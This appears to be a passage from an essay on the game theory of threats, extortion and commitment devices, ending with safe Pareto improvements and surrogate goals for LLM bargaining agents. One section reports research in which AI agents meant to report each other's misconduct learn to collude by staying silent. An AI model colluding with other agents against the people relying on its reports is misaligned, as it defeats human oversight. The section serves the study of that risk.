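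Joan McGregor proposed a broader idea based on bargaining strength. A stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, for instance because there is nobody else to deal with, and if the stronger party can influence whether some serious evil happens to the weaker one. McGregor counts taking advantage of that position as coercion, however the inequality arose. Zimmerman would call it exploitation unless the stronger party had caused the weaker party's predicament. On McGregor's view, the lopsided bargain in which Row gets 4.2 and Column gets 1.2 could be coercive if Column needed the extra 0.2 to survive and could get it only from Row.

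Joel Feinberg judges coercion by the pressure on the person who has to choose. His account counts it as coercive when a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him, even though he did nothing to cause the illness. Payoffs could provide a rough measure of pressure, since they show how much worse refusing is for the target than complying. But a very attractive offer can make that difference as large as a terrible threat can. Feinberg's account also implies that someone with an extreme fear of being patted on the back can be coerced by the prospect of a pat.

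### Five cases

These accounts become easier to compare when applied to the same commitments:

- A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate if the other player does, and will otherwise defect.
- A kidnapper will release a hostage if the family pays, and will otherwise kill her.
- A monopolist will sell at a price well above cost, and will turn away anyone who offers less.
- Workers whose contract has expired will strike unless their employer raises their wages.
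- Two states agree that if either breaks their treaty, the other will impose trade sanctions that hurt both economies.

The table shows whether each commitment contains a threat or, in the last column, whether it is coercive:

| | Statistical baseline | Moral baseline | Schelling | Purpose | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperation** | No | No, unless one player owes the other cooperation | No | No | No |
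| **Ransom demand** | Yes, if the baseline predates the kidnapping | Yes | Only if he would rather not kill her | Yes | Yes |
| **Monopolist's price** | No, if the buyer would otherwise go without | No, unless the buyer has a right to a lower price | Yes, if he would gain by accepting less | Yes, if withholding counts as harm | No |
| **Strike** | Yes, if work would otherwise continue | No, if the workers have a right to strike | Yes | Yes | No, unless they use force |
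| **Treaty penalty** | No before signing, yes afterwards | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless force backs the sanctions |

Conditional cooperation is the only case that no test classifies as a threat, and under the moral baseline this holds only if the players have no prior duty to cooperate. If they had already promised to cooperate, defection would leave the other player worse off than that player was entitled to be. The assumption can be disputed in practice, since one country may think that another has a duty to cut its emissions whether or not anyone else does.

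A monopolist's fixed price can be a threat under Schelling's definition, though few people would call it extortion. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, the monopolist has committed to a price of $50, and a customer offers $30. Selling at $30 would benefit both sides, so the monopolist would rather not carry out his refusal, which therefore has the same structure as burning the barn. But if one discount would force him to lower the price for everybody, he would want to refuse the $30 anyway, and the fixed price would be a warning.

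The statistical baseline is also ambiguous about the price. Without the commitment, the two sides might have failed to agree, or they might have settled on $30. The fixed price is a threat only if the baseline is the expected result of haggling, because refusing it then leaves the customer worse off.

The tests differ most sharply in how they classify strikes. Schelling used a costly strike over a few cents as an example of a threat, and the workers would stop work only in the hope of influencing their employer. But if they have a right to withhold their labour, the employer has no claim to it once the contract has expired, so a test based on rights would not count the strike as a threat. A binding promise not to strike would reverse that result without changing what the strike cost anybody. If the workers had better jobs waiting and would leave unless their wages rose, telling the employer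 so would be a warning.

The harm in the treaty penalty is deliberate, leaves the state that inflicts it worse off, and is intended only to influence the other state. The penalty therefore meets both Schelling's definition and the purpose test as clearly as any commitment in the table. It seems acceptable because both states agreed to it. Of the tests compared here, only the moral baseline takes that agreement into account, because a state that has accepted a penalty for breach can hardly claim a right to escape it.

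### What can an inspector work out from the payoffs?

Suppose an inspector knows the commitment and both players' payoffs, but nothing about their rights or motives. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, the inspector can use it as the statistical baseline and calculate whether refusal would leave the other party worse off. This is harder in Chicken, which has equilibria in which either driver swerves while the other goes straight, because each driver would prefer the baseline that favours them.

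The inspector can also apply Schelling's definition by comparing each committed response with the one the party would choose if it were not committed. This requires knowing the party's own payoffs, but not predicting how the whole game would have gone. For the baseline, those payoffs matter only because they help predict the default outcome.

In a game played once, the two calculations are closely related. Suppose Column makes a demand, and Row would fall below the default payoff by refusing and sticking to Row's default action. Column's response must then differ from Column's default action. But the default outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so Column's default action was already a best reply to Row's default action. Unless the two responses tie, Column would therefore rather not carry out the committed one. Burning the barn is an example, since Column gets −1 by burning it and 1 by defecting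 as usual. Apart from ties, any otherwise clause that pushes Row below the default payoff in this way contains a threat in Schelling's sense.

This agreement makes the calculations more useful for detecting plain extortion, but they also miss some of the same cases. The window-breaker passes both tests because he breaks windows by default and enjoys it. The lopsided bargain of 4.2 and 1.2 also passes both, because Row would defect against a defector anyway. If either commitment is objectionable, the inspector needs another reason to object to it.

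An inspector could partly reconstruct purpose by starting the game earlier. If the game starts after the kidnapping, the kidnapper may prefer killing the hostage to releasing her. If it starts before the kidnapping, he can also stay at home, and the payoffs show that taking a hostage is worth the risk only if someone might pay a ransom. But the inspector can't determine from the payoffs how far back to start, and most contracts don't describe what the parties did before negotiating.

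Rights cannot be inferred from payoffs. An employee who faces dismissal for neglecting work could have the same payoffs as one who faces dismissal for refusing sex, and the employer's payoffs could also be the same in both cases. Anderson's approach also requires facts that payoffs leave out, since a loss of 10 could represent either a beating or a cancelled order.

The inspector also has to learn the parties' payoffs, and the parties may lie about them. Schelling observed that a threatener can pretend to want revenge so badly that carrying out the threat would be worth the damage to himself. If an inspector clears every harm that someone would want to do anyway, an extortionist has a further reason to pretend, or even to become an agent that really wants to do harm.

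## Can commitments be limited so that refusal leaves no one worse off?

Judging commitments one at a time requires knowing a lot about the people who make them. A designer could instead restrict what every commitment device may do after a refusal. The most direct restriction is that a device may offer anything in return for agreement, but must take its owner's default action if the other party refuses. Under this return-to-default rule, anyone who refuses faces the same behaviour as if nobody had made a commitment. "I cooperate if you do" already follows the rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

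### Why refusing is safe and agreements still hold

In a two-player game, the rule still lets players enforce good agreements if the default outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Let *r* and *c* be Row's and Column's default actions, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Row's payoff when Row plays *a* and Column plays *b*. Row's default payoff is *u*(*r*, *c*).

1. Take any agreement that gives each player at least their default payoff on average. It may include a lottery over combinations of actions.
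2. Each player's device carries out its part if the other device contains the same agreement. Otherwise it plays the default action.
3. Suppose Row refuses and Column keeps the device. Column's device doesn't find the agreement, so it plays *c*.
4. Row can now choose any action *a* and gets *u*(*a*, *c*). Because *r* is a best reply to *c*, this is at most *u*(*r*, *c*).
5. The agreement gives Row at least *u*(*r*, *c*), so Row can't gain by refusing. The same argument applies to Column, and the agreement is therefore stable.

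Refusing can't leave Row worse off than the default either, because Row can play *r* and get exactly *u*(*r*, *c*). Under the commitment folk theorem, players could reach any feasible bargain that gave both at least their minmax payoffs. The return-to-default rule raises that minimum to the default payoffs and keeps every bargain above it. If the default is inefficient, some efficient bargain is at least as good for both players, and they can still commit to it.

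Failed negotiations also do less harm. If Row and Column hold out for different agreements, they end up with the default outcome. With devices that punish as harshly as possible, Row could lose a barn over the same misunderstanding.

Devices that respond to actions, rather than to a signed agreement, need a further safeguard. In the game from Harrenstein and colleagues, Column, whose default action is left, extorts Row by committing to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. If Column labels top "acceptance" and bottom "refusal", the device plays the default action after every refusal and so seems to satisfy the rule. The rule therefore has to require the default action in response to the other party's *default action*, which here is top, whatever Column calls it.

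The limit also has to cover unconditional commitments, because a player who commits to an action whatever happens will take it even after a refusal. The drawback is that a large firm could no longer help others coordinate by committing early to a technical standard, unless it would have adopted that standard anyway or the others had agreed.

Step 4 of the proof uses the Nash condition, and without that condition the rule can give bad results. Suppose Column has always cooperated out of kindness while Row defected. If this habit counts as the default, Column's device must keep cooperating after a refusal, and Row will refuse any exchange that gives Row less than 5. Column could still stop cooperating, but couldn't commit to cooperating conditionally.

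### The same fallback in repeated games

This fallback also appears in repeated games without binding commitments. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, considered players who keep to an agreed pattern until somebody departs from it, and then play the Nash equilibrium of the single game forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state that any number of players, if patient enough, can in this way sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than those of a single-game equilibrium.

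In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later round. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if the players value a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

The lopsided bargain of 4.2 and 1.2 requires much more patience. Suppose a public lottery tells Row before each round whether to cooperate. When Row is told to cooperate, Column could gain 2 by defecting and would lose only 0.2 in each later round. Column keeps to the bargain only if a payoff in the next round is worth at least 10/11 of the same payoff now. A binding device removes this obstacle, because Column can't defect before Row's device responds. So even under the return-to-default rule, devices can enforce lopsided bargains that repetition alone would not.

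Harsher punishments would sustain more outcomes in repeated games, but the punishers may not want to carry them out. Holding a player to the minmax payoff may also hurt the punishers, so others have to be ready to punish them if they stop. Returning to a Nash equilibrium doesn't require this threat of further punishment, because every player's part in it is already a best reply. In an introduction reprinted in *Cournot Oligopoly* (1989), Friedman argues that the usual notions of a threat make no sense in such games, and proposes a related idea he calls "temptation". Binding devices could also enforce the harsher punishments, so when they are available, the reason to choose a mild fallback is to protect whoever refuses.

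The return-to-default rule is mild, which limits the outcomes it can support. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. By default, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm could commit first to producing 6, the other's best reply would be to produce 3, and they would earn 18 and 9. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman's result does not guarantee an outcome like this, in which one firm gains at the other's expense. The return-to-default rule excludes it because the second firm would earn less than its default 16. The rule does let both firms cut production to 3 and earn 18 each.

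### What the rule blocks and what it lets through

Most of the coercive commitments in the worked games fail the test:

| Commitment | Response to refusal | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "I cooperate if you do" | Defect, as by default | Yes |
| Row cooperates with probability 0.4 if Column cooperates | Defect, as by default | Yes |
| Column will burn the barn unless Row cooperates | Burn the barn instead of just defecting | No |
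| Column will play right unless Row plays bottom | Right instead of left | No |
| Column will play left only three quarters of the time unless Row signs | A mixture instead of left | No |

The last two are from Harrenstein and colleagues' game, where one player can do better than the default only if the other does worse. Commitments under the rule therefore change neither player's payoff in that game.

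The rule allows the lopsided bargain because its otherwise clause is the same as that of an even exchange. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without a barn, the rule allows every bargain that the folk theorem allows.

The rule also blocks some commitments that raise the total payoff. In the game from Schelling where Row combines a threat with a promise, the commitment raises Row's payoff from 2 to 4 but lowers Column's from its default of 5 to 4. The rule therefore forbids it, and without money the players stay at the default. If Row could pay Column a little more than 1 to accept the same outcome, both would gain.

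### Games with several defaults

Chicken has more than one Nash equilibrium, and the rule gives different results depending on which one counts as the default. Here is a version with numbers:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which each driver tosses a coin to decide. In the third, each driver has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash one time in four.

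If the coin toss is the default, the drivers can agree to both swerve and get 3 each. But suppose the default is that Column goes straight and Row swerves. Column then gets 4, more than any other outcome would give him. Row gets 1 and has nothing to offer Column in exchange for a better outcome.

If each driver programs a device on the assumption that the other swerves by default, both devices go straight when negotiation fails, and the drivers crash even though each followed the rule as they understood it. The rule would also allow a driver to throw out the steering wheel, since a driver who was going to go straight by default may commit to going straight.

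A designer could use a separate fallback for each party. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a result by Dilip Abreu for repeated games, in which players respond to any deviation by switching to the equilibrium that is worst for whoever deviated. Under a similar rule for Chicken, if Row refused, Row would swerve and Column would go straight, and if Column refused, the roles would be reversed. This treats the drivers alike and makes the agreement to swerve stable. But a driver who refuses now gets 1, the minmax payoff in this game, so the rule protects the drivers no better than the original folk theorem did.

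The coin toss is the most even-handed choice, but nobody can show that two particular drivers would have tossed coins. The driver who expected the other to swerve will say that the rule has taken 2 from him.

### Worsening the default before making an offer

A party can also obey the rule after first damaging the position the other will return to if the other refuses. Harrenstein and colleagues mention John Nash's "threat game" and John Harsanyi's "rational threats" as early treatments of threats in bargaining theory. In Nash's version, published in 1953, each player first commits to what they will do if they can't agree, and these threats determine how well each would do without an agreement. The players then bargain. If they can pay each other, they divide equally whatever an agreement would add.

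Suppose Row and Column can transfer money in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 in total and the default is worth 1 to each, so an agreement adds 4 and each player ends up with 3. Now suppose Column can block the ditch that waters Row's fields. Without an agreement, blocking it would lower Row's payoff from 1 to −2 and Column's from 1 to 0.5.

The table compares committing to block the ditch if talks fail with blocking it in advance and offering to reopen it:

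| What Column does | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ditch alone | 3 | 3 |
| Commits to blocking it if talks fail | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Blocks it first and offers to reopen it | 1.5 | 4 |

The return-to-default rule prohibits the commitment in the middle row, because blocking the ditch isn't Column's default action. It allows the offer in the last row, because once the ditch is blocked, Column has no reason to reopen it for nothing, so a refusal leaves it blocked. When the players reach an agreement this way, both are 0.25 worse off than if Column had been free to make the threat, because he has to block the ditch first and loses 0.5 by doing so.

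The rule does discourage some sabotage. A threat that Column never has to carry out benefits him whenever carrying it out would hurt Row more than Column. If he must do the damage in advance, he benefits only when it hurts Row more than twice as much as it hurts him. For example, if blocking the ditch by itself reduced Column's payoff by 2, threatening to block it would raise his final payoff to 3.5, but blocking it first would lower his final payoff to 2.5.

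As with ransomware, a rule-maker could move the default back to a time before the damage, but a device would then need information about what its owner did before switching it on.

### Protection for a bad default

The default can be unjust even if nobody has manipulated it for bargaining purposes. Suppose a man breaks his neighbour's windows because he enjoys it, gaining 1 while she loses 5. The two also trade, and if she stopped trading, she would lose 1 and he would lose 3. If she commits to stop trading unless he leaves her windows alone, he ends up with −2 if he keeps breaking them and 0 if he doesn't. He therefore leaves them alone, which makes her 5 better off and him 1 worse off than in the default.

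The return-to-default rule forbids this commitment because refusing would leave him with −2 instead of his default payoff of 1. She may still pay him to stop, so the rule in effect gives him a right to break windows, and he can sell her that right.

The same restriction would apply to a country that wants to impose sanctions on a polluter, or to workers whose employer expects them to continue at the old wage. A moral baseline would permit the neighbour's pressure, since nobody has a right to break windows. But it would also bring back the disputes over rights that the return-to-default rule was meant to avoid. The rule works best when both sides can tolerate the default and both want something better.

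### One refusal among many

With more than two parties, the designer has to decide what happens to everyone else when one refuses. Suppose five countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. By default nobody cuts and every country gets 0. If all five cut, each gets 5 − 3 = 2.

One option is to end the agreement if any country refuses. The two-player proof still works, because the other four then return to their default actions and the refusing country can get no more than 0. All five therefore have a reason to sign. But if one government refuses by mistake or because it loses a vote at home, the other four lose an agreement that would still have been worth 4 − 3 = 1 to each of them.

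The unanimity requirement also lets any of the five countries demand payment for signing. One country can commit to signing only if the others each pay it 1.75. They would be left with 0.25, which is more than the 0 they would get without its signature, while the holdout would get 9. The bargain is lopsided, but if the others refuse, the holdout just does what it would have done by default.

The other option is to let the agreement continue among those who signed. The country that refuses then gets 4 from the others' cuts instead of 2 from joining. Every country would like to be the one that stays out, and if they all act on this, nobody signs.

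The countries could compromise by making the agreement take effect when at least four sign. If only four sign, each gets 1, and none of them gains by leaving, since that would end the agreement. The fifth does nothing and gets 4. This can produce cooperation, but it also rewards whichever country first convinces the others that it won't sign.

An agreement can also harm people outside it. When the two firms cut production to earn 18 each, the price rises from 4 to 6. Neither firm earns less than its default payoff, so a rule that protects only the parties to the agreement would allow the cartel even though customers pay more.

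### Extortion by reward

An extortionist can deliberately use a third party without punishing anyone. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses an outsider who tells one player, in effect, "Pay me, or I will pay your rival to act against you." In an earlier example from *Game Manipulators*, the outsider offers the payment to the victim. Offering it to the rival instead works in more games and lets the outsider charge a larger fee.

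They illustrate the scheme with a game in which the players have no conflict at all:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Row does better playing bottom and Column does better playing right, whatever the other does. Both then get 10, the best payoff either can have, so they need no commitments.

The outsider now demands 2 from Row and makes a binding promise to pay Column 3 for playing left if Row refuses. After a refusal, Column would play left, which would give 8 + 3 = 11 instead of the 10 from right. Row would still play bottom but get only 6. If Row pays the fee, the original game goes ahead and Row gets 10 − 2 = 8, so Row pays. Column still gets 10, and the outsider collects 2 without giving anyone anything.

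Ramírez and colleagues assume that the original game has exactly one equilibrium without randomizing, so that everyone knows what will happen if Row pays. The payment to Column must then meet two conditions:

- It must be more than Column would lose by switching to left while Row keeps playing the original equilibrium action. Otherwise the old equilibrium would survive.
- It must be more than Column could gain by switching away from left when Row plays the best reply to left. Otherwise the new outcome wouldn't be stable.

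In this example both amounts are 10 − 8 = 2, because Row plays bottom in either case. The payment therefore has to be more than 2.

Row will pay only if the fee is less than the loss the new outcome would cause. That loss is 10 − 6 = 4, so the outsider can charge any amount below 4. The payment promised to Column doesn't limit the fee, since the outsider makes it only if Row refuses. The outsider must bind himself to that promise, because he would gain nothing by paying Column after a refusal.

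The scheme works in games where at least one player gets their best possible payoff by default. In a two-by-two game, the reward moves the rival to the other action and the victim then makes their best reply, so the victim ends up worse off only if the original outcome was the victim's best. Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25 percent of all two-by-two games are vulnerable, counting games by how the players rank the four outcomes. When the reward goes to the victim instead, the share falls to about 16.7 percent. These are proportions of possible games, so they don't show how often people or programs meet such games in practice.

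The Prisoner's Dilemma is not vulnerable to this kind of extortion, because neither player gets their best payoff by default. Row would gain if an outsider paid Column to cooperate. The games most exposed to this extortion are those in which both players already get their best payoff, because the outsider can choose either of them as a victim.

The outsider's position is less secure if the victim can make a counter-offer. *Game Manipulators* includes an example in which the outsider demands 3 from Row and, if Row refuses, will give Row 2 for playing top. Row can refuse, take the 2, and pass it on to Column for playing right. Row then gets 9, which is more than the 7 from paying the fee but less than the 10 Row would have had without the outsider. The outsider loses 2.

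The same defence works against the demand for 2 in the game above. The promised 3 makes left better for Column by only 1, so Row can refuse and offer Column 1.1 to stay with right. Row keeps 8.9 and the outsider gets nothing. But the outsider could have promised Column 5, which would cost the outsider nothing as long as Row gave in. Row would then need to offer Column more than 3 to stay with right, so paying the outsider 2 would be cheaper.

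A second outsider can extort the first. In the example from *Game Manipulators*, the second outsider demands 2 from the first and threatens to pay Column to play right if Row declines the first outsider's offer. Row would then prefer to decline, and the first outsider would have to hand over the gift, so he is better off paying her 2 out of his fee of 3. This takes most of his profit, but Row still pays 3.

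All this assumes that the players work out what will happen after a refusal. *Game Manipulators* also simulates simple learning algorithms that play the game repeatedly and favour whatever has earned them more. Without a counter-offer, the algorithm playing Row learns to decline and take the gift, because this does better on average against Column's possible replies. It ends up with 6, when paying would have earned it 7, and the outsider loses 2. Agents that can't be extorted in this way may therefore still end up worse off because of the attempt.

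Ramírez and colleagues think the scheme suits public blockchains, where anyone can observe pending interactions and post a binding program that pays out if a condition is met. Bots could search for vulnerable games automatically. They present this as a possible application and cite no recorded case.

### Restricting acts or restricting effects

A ban on punishments wouldn't stop the outsider, because all he does after a refusal is give money to someone who welcomes it. The return-to-default rule would stop him if it applied to people outside the game and counted payments as actions, since by default he pays nobody. It wouldn't stop him if it covered only the moves in the original game.

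The alternative is to restrict effects, so that no commitment may leave another party with less than their default payoff after a refusal, however the loss comes about. This rules out the case with the outsider, because Row would fall from 10 to 6. It also rules out the version in which Row receives the gift. In one example from Ramírez and colleagues, Row gets 10 by default and 7 after declining, even with the gift included.

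Enforcing a rule on effects takes more information than enforcing the return-to-default rule, because an inspector must also predict how Column will react to the payment. If Column would refuse it, the same contract is harmless.

A broad enough rule on effects would also block some pressure people may want. *Game Manipulators* gives the example of a government that tells a maker of polluting goods to pay a tax or else accept a subsidy for producing less. The subsidy changes what customers do and leaves the maker worse off, just as the extortionist's gift does. A rule that protects the maker's default payoff has to forbid both.

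The outsider might avoid the rule on effects by paying Column before he makes Row an offer. Suppose Row and Column play their game every month. The outsider pays Column 3 to play left for a month, then offers to stop if Row pays him 2 a month. He would recover his money after two payments. If last month's outcome is the default, Row gets 6 by refusing and 8 by accepting, so the offer looks like a service. An inspector could reject it only by applying something like the purpose test, since the outsider would stop paying Column if Row were unable to pay him.

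## Does requiring consent, or making conflict cheaper, do better?

Every rule about what a device may do after a refusal requires somebody to identify the default, which is what would have happened without the device. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. If a device binds people only once all of them have signed, nobody has to identify the default, because the parties play the original game whenever a signature is missing.

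### What a signature protects against

Suppose Row and Column can use only commitments that both have signed, and Column wants to extort Row by threatening to burn down the barn. To commit to burning it, Column needs Row's signature, which Row won't give. Without a commitment, Column has no reason to burn the barn, so Row can refuse his demand and get the default payoff of 1. The two can still sign a contract to cooperate, which gives them 3 each.

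That contract can simply say that Row and Column both cooperate. It doesn't need a condition like "I cooperate if you do", because neither is bound until both have signed.

Requiring consent also helps in cases that the other tests handled poorly. In Chicken, a driver would need the other driver's consent to lock the steering, so nobody has to decide which of them would have swerved. Two states can still sign a treaty with harsh penalties for breach, even though those penalties would be threats under several definitions.

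Requiring a signature doesn't guarantee good terms, since Column would still sign the lopsided bargain that gives him 1.2. People can also bind themselves in ways no designer controls, such as staking their reputation on a threat.

### Agreement under threat

A kidnapper and a hostage's family could sign a contract to exchange the hostage for money. Once the kidnapper has the hostage, both sides may prefer to sign, so a device that checks only for signatures would enforce the ransom.

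Courts deal with such agreements through the doctrine of duress. Broadly, in English and American law, a person can escape a contract if the other side obtained their agreement by an improper threat that left them no reasonable alternative. The threat doesn't have to be violent. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy with parts from Austin. Austin threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more for parts it had already ordered and gave Austin a further order. Loral couldn't find another supplier in time, so it agreed. New York's highest court ruled that Loral had acted under duress and could recover the price increases.

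Sellers may normally refuse to sell, but Austin's refusal was improper because it had already promised to supply the parts. The doctrine thus resembles Wertheimer's account of coercion, and a judge applying the doctrine has to decide what each party was entitled to.

A program that automatically enforces any contract with valid signatures gives the parties no way to contest a contract on grounds of duress. A designer could let a court cancel contracts, but each party would then have to worry that the other might falsely claim duress to escape a fair bargain.

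### Contracts made of separate promises

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact shows that it can be hard to tell which commitments are multilateral. Member states pass laws promising their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but these laws take effect only when the members together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes. Maine joined in 2024, bringing the total to 209, and the compact has still not reached the threshold.

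The condition protects each state from being the only one to give its votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected. Members can leave, but a state can't wait to see who is winning and then change its mind. If it withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the next term's president or vice president has qualified for office.

A rule that allowed only multilateral commitments would have to either forbid or allow this arrangement, in which separate laws together work like a contract. Forbidding such laws would remove a useful option for parties who can't all sign at once. Allowing them would require the devices to accept conditional commitments that one party makes alone, and a threat can take that form too.

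An extortionist can also turn a threat into a contract. Suppose Column signs a contract hiring an arsonist to burn the barn unless Row cooperates. Everyone bound by this contract has consented to it. The outsider in Ramírez and colleagues' scheme could likewise sign a contract with the victim's rival.

A consent rule protects Row only if it requires consent from everyone a commitment might harm. But a rule that broad would stop much ordinary business. For example, a shop would need its competitor's permission before signing a contract with a cheaper supplier.

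### Harm to people who never signed

If the compact takes effect, it will also change elections for states that never joined. A closely divided state where candidates now campaign heavily could lose much of its influence. Whether this wrongs the state depends on whether it was entitled to that influence, which is again a question about baselines.

Price-matching promises harm outsiders more plainly. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10. There are 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $50 for one. They buy from the cheaper shop and divide equally if the prices are the same. The table shows what one shop earns while the other's posted price is $50:

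| | No promises | Both shops promise to match |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the price at $50** | 50 × $40 = $2,000 | 50 × $40 = $2,000 |
| **Cut the price to $49** | 100 × $39 = $3,900 | 50 × $39 = $1,950 |

Without the promises, each shop gains by undercutting the other, and competition pushes the price down towards $10. The promises remove this gain, because a shop that cuts its price wins no customers when the other immediately matches it. Both shops therefore keep the monopoly price of $50, and customers pay about $4,000 more in total.

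Each promise sounds generous, and it does benefit a customer who finds a lower price elsewhere. The shops haven't threatened anyone and don't need a contract with each other. If they signed one, both would consent, and the customers would still pay $50.

Programs that monitor each other create a similar problem. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct. If each agent gains by reporting but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where "cooperate" means staying silent, so mutual cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on the reports.

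Read this way, the full cooperation in their simulations is a warning. When programs required a probability of at least one half before cooperating, and the signals came from similarities in their code, a fully collusive equilibrium appeared once the signals removed just 7 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of oversight systems should control what agents can learn about each other. They acknowledge a large gap between their small programs and neural networks, but in either case an overseer may want to prevent the visibility that lets two agents trust each other.

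### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Requiring consent is meant to keep devices from enforcing threats. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) instead leave the parties' demands unchanged and try to reduce the damage when those demands clash.

In their example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia want the same desert, where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army and demand the desert, or to hold back and only defend its existing territory. Aliceland's payoff stands first:

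| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war. If they instead raised no armies and sent only their leaders to claim it, nobody would fight and each would get 1. But neither will disarm alone, because an armed neighbour would invade and leave it with −5.

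The parliaments can solve this by forbidding their commissions to raise an army and requiring them to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face a copy of the original game. If they play it as they would have played the original, both leaders claim the desert exactly when there would have been a war. Each country then gets 1 instead of −3, and the payoffs from every other outcome stay the same.

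A safe Pareto improvement is a change of this kind that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the original instructions. The parliaments only need to assume that their commissions play games with the same structure in the same way, and never choose an action when another would be better whatever the opponent does. They don't need to know how likely war was.

For example, if each commission makes a demand with probability one quarter, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1.

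Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, or an armed neighbour could take advantage of it. In the paper's journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement, as long as each player's default payoff is at least their minmax payoff. In their illustration, each program plays the harmless game if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise sends the army to demand the desert. A country that refuses to take part can then get at most 0, less than the 0.75 it expected by default. The return-to-default rule would forbid the instruction to send the army when the programs differ. The countries could avoid needing that instruction by signing a joint contract, an alternative that Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention.

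### A surrogate goal

One party can sometimes make a similar change alone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent and given it a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

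Suppose Alice gains $150 if Bob leaves the market, and leaving costs him $200. The advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in to 60 percent of threats.

| Alice threatens to | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | 0.6 × $150 − 0.4 × $100 = $50 | 0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $500 = $320 |
| Burn $100 | 0.6 × $150 − 0.4 × $100 = $50 | 0.6 × $200 = $120 |

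The surrogate goal makes Bob $200 better off and Alice no worse off, but it removes only the damage she does when he refuses. It doesn't reduce her power to coerce him. She still expects to make $50 by threatening him, and she still drives him out of the market 60 percent of the time.

If Bob's agent always gave in, the surrogate goal wouldn't help Bob. A safe Pareto improvement can't help Row in the barn example either. Row gives in to the threat and gets 0 while Column gets 5, and no other outcome is better for Row without being worse for Column.

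Oesterheld and colleagues consider it an advantage that surrogate goals don't harm the threatener, unlike a commitment never to give in. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone.

With these numbers, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat and might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertisement threat. If it gave in 59 percent of the time, Alice would expect $47.50 from threatening to run the advertisements and $50 from threatening to burn the money. But Alice may ignore the surrogate goal, in which case Bob has changed how his agent responds to a real threat.

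The surrogate threat must also cost Alice no more to carry out than the original. If the advertisements would bring her $60 in new business, running them would cost her only $40, and she wouldn't agree to burn $100 instead. Bob could choose a smaller sum, but he would have to know how much she gains from hurting him.

Alice also has to believe that burning money really bothers Bob's agent. Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of producing this behaviour in language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with a surrogate threat of equal cost. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much worse than either fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, or a procedure with three separate prompts:

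1. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the translated threat, without seeing the surrogate threat or any mention of surrogate goals.

They separated the steps partly because a model that knows burning money is harmless may be less willing to give in. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects in other situations. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. Even if newer models do better, Alice still needs a way to verify which goals Bob's agent has.

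Some safe Pareto improvements may be easier to verify. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check by watching the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

### When cheaper conflict raises demands

These schemes work only if the agents bargain as though conflict were as harmful as before. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia make war less destructive, so that each loses 1 instead of 3 if they fight, and their commissions take this into account. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand half the time instead of a quarter. The probability of war rises from one in sixteen to one in four, and each country's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the commissions had kept making demands a quarter of the time, each country's expected payoff would have risen to 0.875.

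A safe Pareto improvement is meant to prevent this by holding fixed how the agents value conflict. But the people who instruct the agents know that conflict now harms them less, and they may change their instructions. For example, Bob loses nothing when his agent refuses a threat to burn money, so he would like it to refuse more often.

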